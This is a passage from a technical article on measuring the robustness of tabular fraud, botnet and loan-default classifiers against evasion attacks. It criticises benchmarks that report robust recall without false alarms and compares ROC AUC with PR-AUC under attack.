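Each classifier also needs its own threshold, and the attack has to use it. Suppose an analyst trains a second classifier on the same example and gives positives a weight of 99. It ranks the rows the same way, but at a threshold of 0.5 the attack success rate is 10% instead of 39%. The second classifier looks much more robust only because it flags more rows. If the analyst sets both thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%, the success rate is 24% for both classifiers.

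### Thresholds in recent studies

Several recent studies do not report the decision threshold used in their experiments. Zeng and colleagues, for example, count changed predictions without stating the threshold. On CCFD, their main attack changed no predictions, but the neural network's PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598. The attack had made the ranking worse, and some predictions might have changed at a different threshold.

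In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) also count changed predictions, on network traffic, and do not specify a threshold in their set-up. They gave their classifiers equal numbers of benign and malicious rows to learn from. Lunghi and colleagues also balanced all their datasets because, they argue, class balance does not directly affect their attack. The attack learns from the detector's decisions, so it automatically uses the detector's threshold. But balancing changes the fraud probability that the threshold represents. A threshold of 0.5 on a balanced version of CCFD corresponds to a fraud probability of only 0.17% at the original prevalence.

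In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give 0.5 as an example of a "predefined decision threshold" but do not say which value they used. They trained a logistic regression on CCFD after applying SMOTE, then used FGSM to attack the frauds it detected, which reduced recall from 92% to 56%. FGSM takes a single fixed step, so it cannot stop too early as the attacks on German Credit did, but both recall figures still depend on the threshold.

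Recall also stayed at 56% however far they increased the step beyond 2.2, and no choice of threshold explains this. In a logistic regression, each increase in the step should lower the log-odds of fraud by a proportional amount, so a large enough step would push every fraud's score below any threshold. One possible cause is that some frauds score so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, in which case FGSM leaves those rows unchanged at every step size. The attack may therefore never have altered the frauds that were still detected.

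## Why recall under attack must be read with false alarms

Lowering the threshold raises recall under attack, but it also increases false alarms. If the bank flagged all 100,000 payments, it would catch all 500 frauds however well the fraudsters disguised them, so its recall under attack would be 100%. But it would also raise 99,500 false alarms. At $4 each, these would cost $398,000, about four times the $98,000 the bank would lose with no detector.

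Training sometimes accidentally produces a detector that flags every input, and ranking detectors by robust recall alone puts it first.

### What TabularBench counts

Simonetto and colleagues built TabularBench to compare defences for neural networks on tabular data. They trained five types of network (TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME) on four datasets (phishing addresses, CTU-13, Lending Club and WiDS), each with and without adversarial training. They repeated the training with synthetic rows from up to six methods, for a total of 270 networks. A fifth dataset, of malware, appears only in the main table because the attack barely affected any network trained on it.

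The attack comes from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). It first takes ten gradient steps and repairs the row after each one. If the network still detects the row, the attack runs a slower genetic search for 100 generations. Against TabTransformer on phishing addresses, the gradient steps alone cut recall from 93.6% to 10.9%, the search alone cut it to 18.2%, and both together cut it to 8.9%.

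The benchmark attacks only the positive rows that the network detected. Rows that it missed stay missed, so the "robust accuracy" in the main table is robust recall, and the clean "accuracy" next to it is clean recall. For TabTransformer on CTU-13, the main table lists a clean "accuracy" of 95.3%, which matches the recall in the appendix, but the network classifies more than 99.9% of all rows correctly. For STG on Lending Club, the main table lists 66.4%, while the appendix lists a recall of 66.0% and an accuracy of 64.6%. The small difference between the two recall figures is probably because the attack ran on a sample of the defaults.

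Simonetto and colleagues argue that, because they consider a single class, robust accuracy is the only relevant metric. That is reasonable when comparing one network before and after an attack, since altering positive rows cannot change its false-positive rate. The argument fails when comparing different networks, because their false-positive rates differ.

### Working out the false-positive rate

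The benchmark's appendix lists each network's precision and recall on clean data but not its false-positive rate, which has to be calculated. The calculation starts from the earlier formula for precision, *P*, in terms of recall, *R*, and the false-positive rate, *F*:

*P* = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

Dividing the true positives by the false alarms gives the odds that a flagged row is positive:

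*P*/(1 − *P*) = π/(1 − π) × *R*/*F*

Solving for the false-positive rate gives

*F* = *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P* × π/(1 − π)

Half the rows in the phishing data are positive, so the last factor is 1. TabNet trained with synthetic rows from WGAN, a generative network, has a recall of 0.997 and a precision of 0.564. Its false-positive rate is therefore 0.997 × 0.436/0.564, or 77%. The table below shows the same calculation for five other networks.

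| Network for phishing addresses | Recall | Recall under attack | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet, WGAN rows | 99.7% | 95.2% | 56.4% | 77% |
| TabNet, CTGAN rows | 99.4% | 94.8% | 62.5% | 60% |
| TabNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 91.8% | 62.6% | 59% |
| STG, adversarial training | 94.3% | 90.0% | 81.2% | 22% |
| VIME, adversarial training | 93.4% | 69.8% | 91.7% | 8% |
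| TabNet, no defence | 93.7% | 11.0% | 95.4% | 5% |

The first four rows are the four most robust of the 70 phishing networks, but three of them flag more than half of all legitimate addresses. The best network that flags fewer than 10% of legitimate addresses is VIME with adversarial training, which keeps 69.8% recall under attack. The best that flags fewer than 5% is TabNet with no defence, which keeps 11.0% recall.

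### Botnets caught and false alarms raised

CTU-13 has few enough positives to convert the rates into counts. Its test set has 407 botnet rows and about 54,700 benign ones.

| Network for CTU-13 | Botnet rows caught | Caught under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIME, CTGAN rows | 407 | 407 | about 54,700 |
| STG, TVAE rows and adversarial training | 400 | 400 | about 31,100 |
| STG, no defence | 388 | 388 | 7 |
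| VIME, adversarial training | 387 | about 383 | 1 |
| VIME, no defence | 387 | about 166 | 1 |
| TabNet, no defence | 391 | 0 | 17 |

VIME with rows from CTGAN, another generative network, flags everything, so its recall under attack is 100% and its precision is 0.007, the same as the prevalence. The second network, trained with rows from the generator TVAE, catches 12 more botnet rows than STG with no defence but raises about 31,000 more false alarms. It still ranks first among the STG networks in a screenshot of the benchmark's leaderboard, which Simonetto and colleagues sorted by recall under attack. The next two networks in that list raise about 6,000 and 3,900 false alarms, and all three rank above networks that raise seven. The leaderboard shows precision in a separate column, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

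The two VIME networks without synthetic rows make a fairer comparison. Without an attack, each catches 387 botnet rows and raises one false alarm, so flagging more rows cannot explain why adversarial training raised the number caught under attack from about 166 to 383. These figures still depend on the strength of the attack. When Simonetto and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 generations instead of 100, undefended VIME's recall fell to zero, while STG and TabTransformer remained robust.

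### Adversarial training on Lending Club

On Lending Club, changes in accuracy point the wrong way. The false-positive rates below follow from the formula, with a prevalence of 20.1%.

| Network for Lending Club | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG, no defence | 64.6% | 66.0% | 36% | 53.6% |
| STG, adversarial training | 78.8% | 17.2% | 6% | 12.1% |
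| RLN, no defence | 64.1% | 68.5% | 37% | 0.0% |
| RLN, adversarial training | 62.8% | 69.3% | 39% | 63.0% |

Adversarial training raised STG's accuracy by 14 points, but the network stopped detecting most defaults. It now flags far fewer loans, both those that default and those that are repaid, and its accuracy rose because 80% of borrowers repay. Predicting repayment for everyone would give an even higher accuracy of 79.9%.

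RLN's defensive training worked, although its accuracy fell slightly. Under attack, the undefended network missed every default it had previously detected, while the defended network kept 63% recall. The defended network's false-positive rate rose by only two percentage points, far too little to explain the difference in recall.

Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improves robustness in all cases, but their main table shows robustness falling in five of 25. The largest drop is for STG on Lending Club. Much of that drop comes from a stricter effective threshold, which recall alone cannot distinguish from damage to the model. The network's ROC AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell only from 0.709 to 0.679.

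### Collapsed classifiers

A collapsed classifier gives nearly every row the same label at its operating threshold. Of the benchmark's 270 networks, 17 have 100% recall under attack, and all 17 label nearly every row positive. Another 15 detect essentially no positives. Ranking by robust recall puts the first group at the top and the second at the bottom, although neither is useful. Ranking by accuracy would reverse the order, because networks that detect no botnets on CTU-13 are still 99.3% accurate.

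Simonetto and colleagues say that they leave collapsed networks out of the main text, and they list every network in the appendix. They define collapse as a Matthews correlation of zero, meaning labels no better than chance. This definition is too narrow because it misses networks that raise many false alarms. TabNet with WGAN rows flags 77% of legitimate addresses but has a correlation of 0.35, and the STG network with 31,100 false alarms has a correlation of 0.07.

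The main table also includes three collapsed networks, all of them TabNet after adversarial training. Two are easy to spot because their clean recall is 0.2% on CTU-13 and 0.0% on Lending Club. The third, on WiDS, flags about 98% of the patients who survived, yet its scores in the table improve. Clean recall, which the table labels "accuracy", rises from 79.8% to 98.4%, and robust recall rises from 5.3% to 58.4%. The appendix reports the same clean recall, but with a precision of 9.0% and a true accuracy of 10.4%, down from 77.7%.

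Although this network flagged almost everyone, the attack still caused it to miss about 40% of the deaths. Before the attack, the network's scores for those patients may have been only just above the threshold.

The tables do conflict on a different WiDS figure, the recall under attack for STG with no defence. The main table gives 50.3%, while the appendix and *Constrained Adaptive Attack* both give 63.8%. The lower figure matches VIME's in the next column, so it is probably a copying error. Using 63.8%, adversarial training lowers STG's robust recall on WiDS by 18.6 points instead of 5.1. As on Lending Club, the adversarially trained network flags fewer rows, and its false-positive rate falls from 22% to 10%.

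Simonetto and colleagues checked whether the synthetic data had caused the collapse. On Lending Club, they compared loans generated by WGAN, which had led to a collapse, with loans from CTGAN and TableGAN, which they considered healthy, and found no clear difference. But TabNet detected only 4.2% of defaults after training with CTGAN loans and 1.6% with TableGAN loans, so it had nearly collapsed in those cases too. The other four types of network did not collapse with data from any of the three generators.

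The threshold is a more likely cause in many of these cases. VIME with CTGAN rows flags everything on CTU-13, but its ROC AUC is 0.972, so it ranks botnet rows well above most benign ones. A higher threshold would make it a working detector. The researchers tuned their networks to maximise AUC, which is unaffected by every score lying on the same side of the threshold. For a few networks, the ranking itself failed. On WiDS, VIME with CTGAN rows has an AUC of 0.482, slightly worse than guessing.

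### A generator that adds defaults

Ignoring false alarms also affected one of the benchmark's main conclusions about clean data. Simonetto and colleagues name CTGAN as the best source of synthetic rows for clean performance, which they measure by recall. The table shows CTGAN's effect on Lending Club without adversarial training.

| Network | Recall without and with CTGAN rows | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
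|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.9% → 71.5% | 63.3% → 61.4% | 0.717 → 0.711 |
| RLN | 68.5% → 70.3% | 64.1% → 62.0% | 0.719 → 0.709 |
| VIME | 67.1% → 76.6% | 64.5% → 57.1% | 0.714 → 0.706 |
| STG | 66.0% → 84.1% | 64.6% → 50.3% | 0.709 → 0.705 |

Under attack, recall rose for all four networks, while accuracy and AUC fell. The networks flagged more defaults but also more repaid loans, so the higher recall does not mean they got better at telling the two apart. STG's false-positive rate rose from 36% to 58%.

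The likely reason is that CTGAN generates too many defaults. The benchmark's statistical tests include the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For a label that is either 0 or 1, this gap is the difference in the share of 1s. By this measure, the share of defaults among CTGAN's loans was 29 percentage points higher than among TableGAN's and 19 points higher than among WGAN's. At least 29% of CTGAN's loans must therefore have been defaults, compared with 20% of real ones. Half of each training batch was synthetic, so the extra defaults acted like a class weight and lowered the effective threshold.

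### What balanced test sets do to precision

Reporting precision next to robust recall would have exposed most of these networks, but precision depends on the test set's prevalence. The attack on the bank's detector halves its recall, which also halves the odds that a flagged payment is fraudulent. At the bank's real prevalence, the odds fall from 400:500 to 200:500, so precision falls from 44% to 29%. On a test set with equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments, the odds fall from about 159:1 to 80:1, so precision falls only from 99.4% to 98.8%.

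A balanced test set can also make an unusable detector look acceptable. Under attack, STG with adversarial training has 80% precision on the phishing data. If 1% of the addresses people encountered were phishing pages, its precision would be 4% at the same recall and false-positive rate. For VIME with adversarial training, precision would fall from 89% to 8%.

### F1, Matthews correlation and balanced accuracy

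Many papers combine both kinds of error in one score, such as F1. The Matthews correlation also takes account of the true negatives, *TN*:

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

It is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. The table gives all three for the bank's detector before and after the attack.

| Measure | At 0.5% prevalence | On a balanced test set |
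|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% → 40% | 80% → 40% |
| Precision | 44% → 29% | 99.4% → 98.8% |
| F1 | 0.57 → 0.33 | 0.89 → 0.57 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.59 → 0.33 | 0.81 → 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.90 → 0.70 |

At the bank's prevalence, all three metrics change far more under attack than accuracy does. But F1 and the Matthews correlation also depend heavily on the test set's class balance. On balanced data, the detector's F1 under attack is 0.57, the same as its F1 at the real prevalence with no attack.

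F1 also doesn't show which kind of error increased. The attack lowers it to 0.33 by adding 200 missed frauds. If there were no attack and the detector raised 1,500 false alarms instead of 500, F1 would be 800/(800 + 1,500 + 100), which is also 0.33. The bank would lose $60,800 under the attack and $25,600 with the extra false alarms.

The Matthews correlation has the same weakness. When positives are rare and the detector leaves most negatives unflagged, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall, so a fall in either lowers it. About 1,860 extra false alarms would reduce it as much as the attack does.

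Balanced accuracy averages the recalls of the two classes, so it does not depend on prevalence, but it gives one percentage point of false positive rate the same weight as one point of fraud recall. At the bank, the first is 995 legitimate payments and the second is five frauds. The attacked detector caught 200 frauds and raised 500 false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.70. A detector that caught 400 frauds and raised 40,300 false alarms would have the same score. This is how random undersampling could raise balanced accuracy in the comparison by Liu and colleagues while cutting average precision by more than half.

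### Robust recall at a fixed false-positive rate

It is better to hold false alarms constant and compare recall. Let τ_α be the threshold at which a classifier flags a share α of unaltered negative rows. Robust recall at that false-positive rate is

*RR*(α) = P(min *s*(*x′*) > τ_α, given that *x* is positive)

where the minimum covers every feasible change within the attacker's budget. To estimate it, the evaluator finds each classifier's τ_α on clean validation data and counts the positives that the attack cannot push below it. A real attack may not find the true minimum, so the measured figure can be too high.

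Under this rule, a classifier that gives every row the same score has zero robust recall at α = 1%, because any threshold flags either every row or none, and flagging every row exceeds the limit. VIME with CTGAN rows would get a new threshold on CTU-13, and its robust recall would reflect how well it ranks rows under attack. The STG networks on Lending Club would be compared under the same false-positive limit instead of at rates of 36% and 6%, which would show how adversarial training affects their ranking.

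The measure also carries over from one prevalence to another, provided that the rows within each class are similar, so readers can calculate precision for their own setting. With a robust recall of 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, precision is 29% when 0.5% of payments are fraudulent and 7% when 0.1% are. A bank that knows its costs may prefer to compare total losses under attack, which would better guide its own decision. But another bank could not reuse those figures, because they depend on the first bank's prevalence and costs.

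Robust recall depends heavily on α. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the same attack leaves a robust recall of 28% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 80% at a rate of 5%. The ranking of two classifiers may also change between those rates. The evaluator should therefore choose a rate the operator could tolerate before seeing the results. If the bank's staff can handle about 500 false alarms per 100,000 payments, α is 0.5%.

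The number of negative rows limits how low the false-positive rate α can be set. The CTU-13 test set has enough for a rate of 0.1%, which corresponds to about 55 false alarms. The phishing test set has only about 1,430 legitimate addresses, so a rate of 1% corresponds to about 14 false alarms and a rate of 0.1% to one or two. Simonetto and colleagues have released their trained networks, so other researchers could rerun the attack at matched false-positive rates, though on the phishing data they could not go much below 1%.

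## Areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves under attack

Robust recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends on the rate the evaluator picks. Many studies avoid this choice by using the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve, which averages over every possible threshold. Both areas depend only on how the detector ranks the rows.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it, ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0.5 for a random one and 0 for a ranking that puts every legitimate payment above every fraud.

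The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and PR-AUC is the area under the curve. Analysts often compute PR-AUC as average precision. They go down the ranking, record the precision each time they reach a fraud case, and average those values. A random ranking has a PR-AUC of about π, the prevalence.

### Ten payments ranked by hand

Suppose a detector ranks ten payments from most to least suspicious, with F for a fraud and L for a legitimate payment:

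F F L L L L L L F L

Three frauds and seven legitimate payments make 21 pairs. The first two frauds outrank all seven legitimate payments, and the third outranks one, so 15 pairs are in the right order and ROC AUC is 15/21. Precision is 1/1 at the first fraud, 2/2 at the second and 3/9 at the third, for a mean of 0.778.

An attacker now disguises the top fraud, which drops to sixth place:

F L L L L F L L F L

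| | Ranks of the frauds | ROC AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1, 2, 9 | 15/21 = 0.714 | 0.778 |
| After the attack | 1, 6, 9 | 11/21 = 0.524 | 0.556 |

Here the two areas fall by similar amounts, but on a large dataset with few positives the drops can differ greatly. The next table uses the earlier example with normally distributed scores, in which the attack lowers every positive score by half a standard deviation.

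| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC, at any prevalence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PR-AUC at 50% prevalence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PR-AUC at 1% prevalence | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 75% | 57% |

The attack lowers ROC AUC by only 2 points, but at a 1% false-positive rate it makes the classifier miss about a quarter of the positives it previously detected. PR-AUC falls by 2% or 30%, depending on how many negatives the dataset contains.

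### Does rarity make PR-AUC the better measure?

Zeng and colleagues make PR-AUC the primary measure in FraudBench because frauds are rare and accuracy can stay high when a model ranks them badly. That is a good argument against accuracy but not against ROC AUC, which avoids the same problem. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) argues against ROC AUC because, when one transaction in a thousand is laundering, a model can have a high ROC AUC and still raise more false alarms than investigators can handle.

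McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that PR-AUC is better than ROC AUC when classes are imbalanced. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing to support it, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise finds no grounds for calling ROC AUC misleading. It argues that critics confuse how rare a condition is with how harmful it is to miss.

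McDermott and colleagues' case rests on a theorem about what each area averages. For a positive row with score *t*, let *F*(*t*) be the share of negatives that score higher and *G*(*t*) the share of all rows that score higher. Then

ROC AUC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of *F*(*t*)/*G*(*t*)

with both averages taken over the positive rows. The second formula follows from the first because the precision at score *t* is 1 − (1 − π)*F*(*t*)/*G*(*t*). Apart from the fixed factor (1 − π), the only difference is the division by *G*(*t*). That share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so PR-AUC penalises a false alarm there far more than one lower down.

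The effect is easiest to see by correcting one mistake at a time. Take a legitimate payment directly above a fraud and swap the two. If the fraud is the *k*-th in the ranking and moves from rank *r* to rank *r* − 1, the swap adds

1/(*n*₊*n*₋) to ROC AUC, and *k*/(*r*(*r* − 1)*n*₊) to average precision,

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of frauds and legitimate payments. After the attack on the ten payments, moving the second fraud from sixth to fifth place or the third from ninth to eighth adds the same 0.048 to ROC AUC. The first swap adds 0.022 to average precision and the second only 0.014.

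McDermott and colleagues state as a second theorem that correcting the higher of two mistakes always adds more to PR-AUC. This is usually true for average precision, but there are exceptions. In the ranking L L L L F F F L F, correcting the upper mistake adds 0.0125 and correcting the lower one adds 0.0139, because precision rises along the run of frauds. Such runs are unusual when frauds are few, though an attack that pushes many frauds down together could create one.

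The dispute is therefore about which mistakes matter, and prevalence does not determine that. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC AUC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for uses where a missed positive is very harmful, because the operator will then set a low threshold and mistakes far down the ranking will count. They recommend PR-AUC where false positives are much more harmful than misses and operators act only on the top of the ranking.

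They also warn that PR-AUC favours groups with more positives. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, and the model ranked both groups about equally well. Choosing model changes by their effect on PR-AUC improved the ranking in the first group and, in one version of the experiment, worsened it in the second. Results on four real datasets were mixed, but the bias was clearer where the groups' positive rates differed more. A bank that picks its most robust detector by PR-AUC could therefore neglect a type of payment in which fraud has so far been uncommon.

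### A team that can review 900 alerts

The bank fits both cases that McDermott and colleagues describe. A missed fraud costs it 49 times as much as a false alarm, which favours ROC AUC. But its staff can review only about 900 alerts per 100,000 payments, which favours PR-AUC.

If the staff review all 900, the order within those 900 doesn't affect how many frauds they catch. A swap that moves a fraud from rank 901 to rank 900 does. ROC AUC gives this swap the same weight as one at rank 50,000, which has no effect on the review. Average precision gives it about 2,500 times as much weight as the latter, but only about a thousandth of the weight of a swap between the first two places. PR-AUC is closer to what the team needs, but most of its sensitivity is to the order of a few payments that the staff would review anyway.

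Two recent simulations show how the ROC and precision-recall areas can each mislead. The first, *PixSim* (2026), simulates fraud on an instant-payment network where 0.0056% of payments are fraudulent. Removing one set of features raised the detector's ROC AUC to 0.99 but cut the share of stolen money it caught within the alert budget from 88% to 43%. The features had mattered mainly at the very top of the ranking, which barely affects ROC AUC when there are millions of legitimate payments.

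*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) tested money-laundering detectors on 303,129 simulated payments with 44 confirmed positives. Adding information about the network of accounts nearly tripled PR-AUC, from 0.0053 to 0.0144. But at a review capacity of 200 alerts a day, recall fell from 90.9% to 79.5% (from 40 positives to 35). With 44 positives, a single positive ranked second contributes 0.011 to average precision, more than the whole improvement. Abolfadl concludes that expected cost should be used to choose between models and PR-AUC should be used as a diagnostic.

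Neither simulation included an evasion attack, but an attack can cause the same disagreement because it also moves frauds up or down at particular points in the ranking.

Several studies measure recall at the team's capacity directly. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* gives the share of fraudulent dollars among the highest-scoring 0.1% to 5% of payments. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of money laundering through insurance, averages recall over three budgets that the insurer considers realistic:

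0.25 × recall in the top 2% + 0.5 × recall in the top 4% + 0.25 × recall in the top 6%

When the classifier is under attack, an evaluator can compute the same average from the disguised frauds that remain in each queue. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) argues that neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve limits the share of flagged rows that are false alarms. It replaces them with an area based on the highest recall possible under such a limit.

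There is also a statistical argument for ROC AUC. In the simulations in *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023), ROC AUC was generally better than PR-AUC at distinguishing two classifiers of similar quality on a limited sample, but PR-AUC was better for choosing among strong classifiers when positives are rare. A strong classifier may no longer be strong under attack, so PR-AUC could lose this advantage in robustness studies, though Beam did not test that.

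### The lowest possible PR-AUC

Robustness papers often report the percentage by which an attack lowers PR-AUC. This percentage is not easy to interpret, because PR-AUC cannot fall to zero. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) proved that its minimum depends only on prevalence.

The worst possible ranking puts every negative above every positive. To reach a recall of *r*, the detector then has to flag all the negatives, a share 1 − π of the table, before it flags a share π*r* that are positive. Its precision at that point is

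π*r* / (1 − π + π*r*)

Averaging this over all values of *r* from 0 to 1 gives

minimum PR-AUC = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π)/π

When the prevalence π is small, a completely reversed ranking has an area under the precision-recall curve of about π/2, half that of a random ranking. On a balanced table, where π is 50%, the reversed ranking scores 0.31.

Boyd and colleagues suggest a rescaled score, which is 0 for the worst ranking and 1 for the best at any prevalence:

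rescaled PR-AUC = (PR-AUC − minimum)/(1 − minimum)

The table applies both formulas to Zeng and colleagues' results for the undefended neural network under their main attack, without constraints.

| Dataset | Random | Minimum | Clean | Attacked | Fall in PR-AUC | Fall in rescaled PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.200 | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.105 | 65.9% | 100% |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.433 | 0.075 | 82.6% | 86% |
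| Sparkov | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.626 | 0.005 | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| CCFD | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.683 | 0.598 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The attack did more damage on Lending Club than on IEEE-CIS, although the percentage fall that Zeng and colleagues report is larger on IEEE-CIS. The attacked network still ranks payments better than chance on IEEE-CIS, but on Lending Club its PR-AUC is at its minimum, so nearly every default ranks below nearly every repaid loan. The reported fall on Lending Club is only 65.9% because the clean score was already close to the minimum.

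The Lending Club figure of 0.105 is slightly below the minimum possible area under the precision-recall curve. Prevalence rounds to 20.0%, which puts the minimum between 0.1071 and 0.1077, so rounding cannot explain the discrepancy. The cause is more likely how the software computed the area. If many loans share the same score, the curve has few points, and joining them with straight lines underestimates the area for a reversed ranking, giving a value as low as 0.100 in the extreme case.

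The reversed ranking also shows whether the attack hid defaults or just made good loans look bad, which the flip counts did not show. If nearly every default ranks below nearly every repaid loan, no threshold can catch many defaults without also flagging almost all the repaid loans. So the attack hid nearly all the defaults that the network had detected, unless the network was already flagging almost everyone.

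Rescaling does not make PR-AUC comparable across tables with different prevalence. In the example with normally distributed scores, the same attack lowers the rescaled PR-AUC by 3% at a prevalence of 50% and by 30% at 1%. Boyd and colleagues found the same problem when predicting who advises whom in a university department. A model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives had a rescaled PR-AUC of 0.785 on a balanced test set and 0.316 on one with 4% positives. Without rescaling, the values were 0.851 and 0.330, so rescaling removed little of the difference.

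The rescaled score of a random ranking also varies between datasets, and would be 0.10 on Lending Club and 0.02 on IEEE-CIS. Boyd and colleagues considered setting the random score to zero but rejected the idea, partly because rankings worse than random would then have negative scores. For an attacked classifier, a negative score would be useful because it would show that the attack had made the ranking worse than random. ROC AUC already makes this visible, because a random ranking scores 0.5 at every prevalence.

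### FraudBench's scores by protocol

Zeng and colleagues also report PR-AUC for their other protocols.

| Dataset | Clean | Unconstrained | Filtered | Repaired | Repaired, columns frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

As noted earlier, the filtered scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are the same as the clean scores. In the last column, which is the closest to a real attacker, the attack lowers the network's PR-AUC by 5% on IEEE-CIS and 20% on Sparkov, but it still reverses the ranking on Lending Club. Of these three datasets, Lending Club has the smallest percentage fall without constraints and by far the largest with them.

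The protocol also changes which type of model looks most robust. The next table gives results for Square Attack, which also works on XGBoost. Each cell shows PR-AUC first without constraints, then after filtering.

| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.651 / 0.651 | 0.774 / 0.774 | 0.728 / 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 / 0.432 | 0.037 / 0.548 | 0.063 / 0.516 |
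| Lending Club | 0.121 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.360 | 0.139 / 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 / 0.625 | 0.109 / 0.678 | 0.074 / 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS the order reverses completely, with the neural network first without constraints and last after filtering. The network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its clean scores on all three datasets that have rules to enforce, so the second figure in each cell roughly measures clean performance. Zeng and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that the protocol can determine which model a bank would choose, but it mostly shows that the best model without an attack is not the best under one.

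Some of the top-scoring models still perform poorly. On Lending Club without constraints, XGBoost scores highest at 0.179, but a random ranking would score 0.200, so all three models rank the attacked loans worse than chance.

The choice of attack also matters. On CCFD, XGBoost keeps a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack, but HopSkipJump reduces it to 0.002, close to the minimum of 0.001. The two figures are not directly comparable because HopSkipJump has no fixed budget. Zeng and colleagues ran HopSkipJump only on XGBoost, as a partial check.

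Their comparison of defences uses the unconstrained attack on CCFD and the frozen-column version on the other datasets. Adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. On CCFD it made little difference (0.598 and 0.580). Clipping extreme values before prediction did not help on any dataset.

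On Lending Club and IEEE-CIS, the defended network scores higher under attack than the undefended one on clean data (0.308 and 0.433). Adversarial training may have improved the ranking generally, or the attack may have worked poorly against the defended network. The defended network's clean scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison includes only its scores under attack.

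The ensemble comes first on CCFD at 0.794 and last on IEEE-CIS at 0.030. Each dataset has only one protocol in the comparison, so it is hard to say whether the protocol or the data causes this change. The ensemble also contains XGBoost, which has no gradient for the main attack to follow, so the ensemble's scores may come from a different attack. Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble as a comparison between models, not as a defence.

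### Why a ranking measure needs an attack on the ranking

All these scores rest on the assumption that the attack is designed to damage the ranking. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *AdAUC* that an attack designed to lower accuracy may not damage it. They illustrate this with a diagram in which accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while ROC AUC rises from 0.714 to 0.762.

Those figures fit ten rows with three positives, since 0.714 is 15/21 and 0.762 is 16/21. The ten payments from the start of this section can reproduce them. Suppose the detector flags the top three payments, F F L. It wrongly flags one legitimate payment and misses the fraud in ninth place, so its accuracy is 80%. The attack pushes the two detected frauds just below the threshold. It also alters the third fraud, whose score happens to rise, though not by enough for the detector to flag it. The new ranking is

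L F F L L F L L L L

and the detector flags only the first payment.

| | Accuracy | ROC AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 80% | 0.714 | 0.778 |
| After the attack | 60% | 0.762 | 0.556 |

After the attack, the detector misses every fraud, but ROC AUC rises because the third fraud climbed past three legitimate payments, while the two previously detected frauds each fell below only one. Average precision falls because those two drops are at the top of the ranking.

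ROC AUC can rise only if some fraud's score rises or some legitimate payment's score falls, so an attack that lowers the score of every fraud cannot raise it. A rise can happen when the attacker works from a substitute model, or looks only at the detector's decisions and so has no reason to lower the score of a fraud that the detector already misses. The diagram shows a hypothetical case. In Hou and colleagues' tests on image datasets with about one positive for every nine negatives, ordinary attacks damaged ROC AUC severely. On one version of CIFAR-10, 20 steps of PGD cut it from 0.726 to 0.004. Their remedy, adversarial training aimed at ROC AUC, kept it at 0.528 under the same attack, compared with 0.432 for adversarial training with the usual loss.

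Attacks that stop at the threshold are a more common problem. Suppose an attacker pushes all 400 frauds the bank had detected just below τ. Recall drops from 80% to zero. But each fraud falls past at most the 500 legitimate payments, out of 99,500, that the bank was flagging, so ROC AUC falls by no more than 0.004. Average precision could fall by as much as 0.59. An evaluator who reported only ROC AUC would conclude that the attack had failed.

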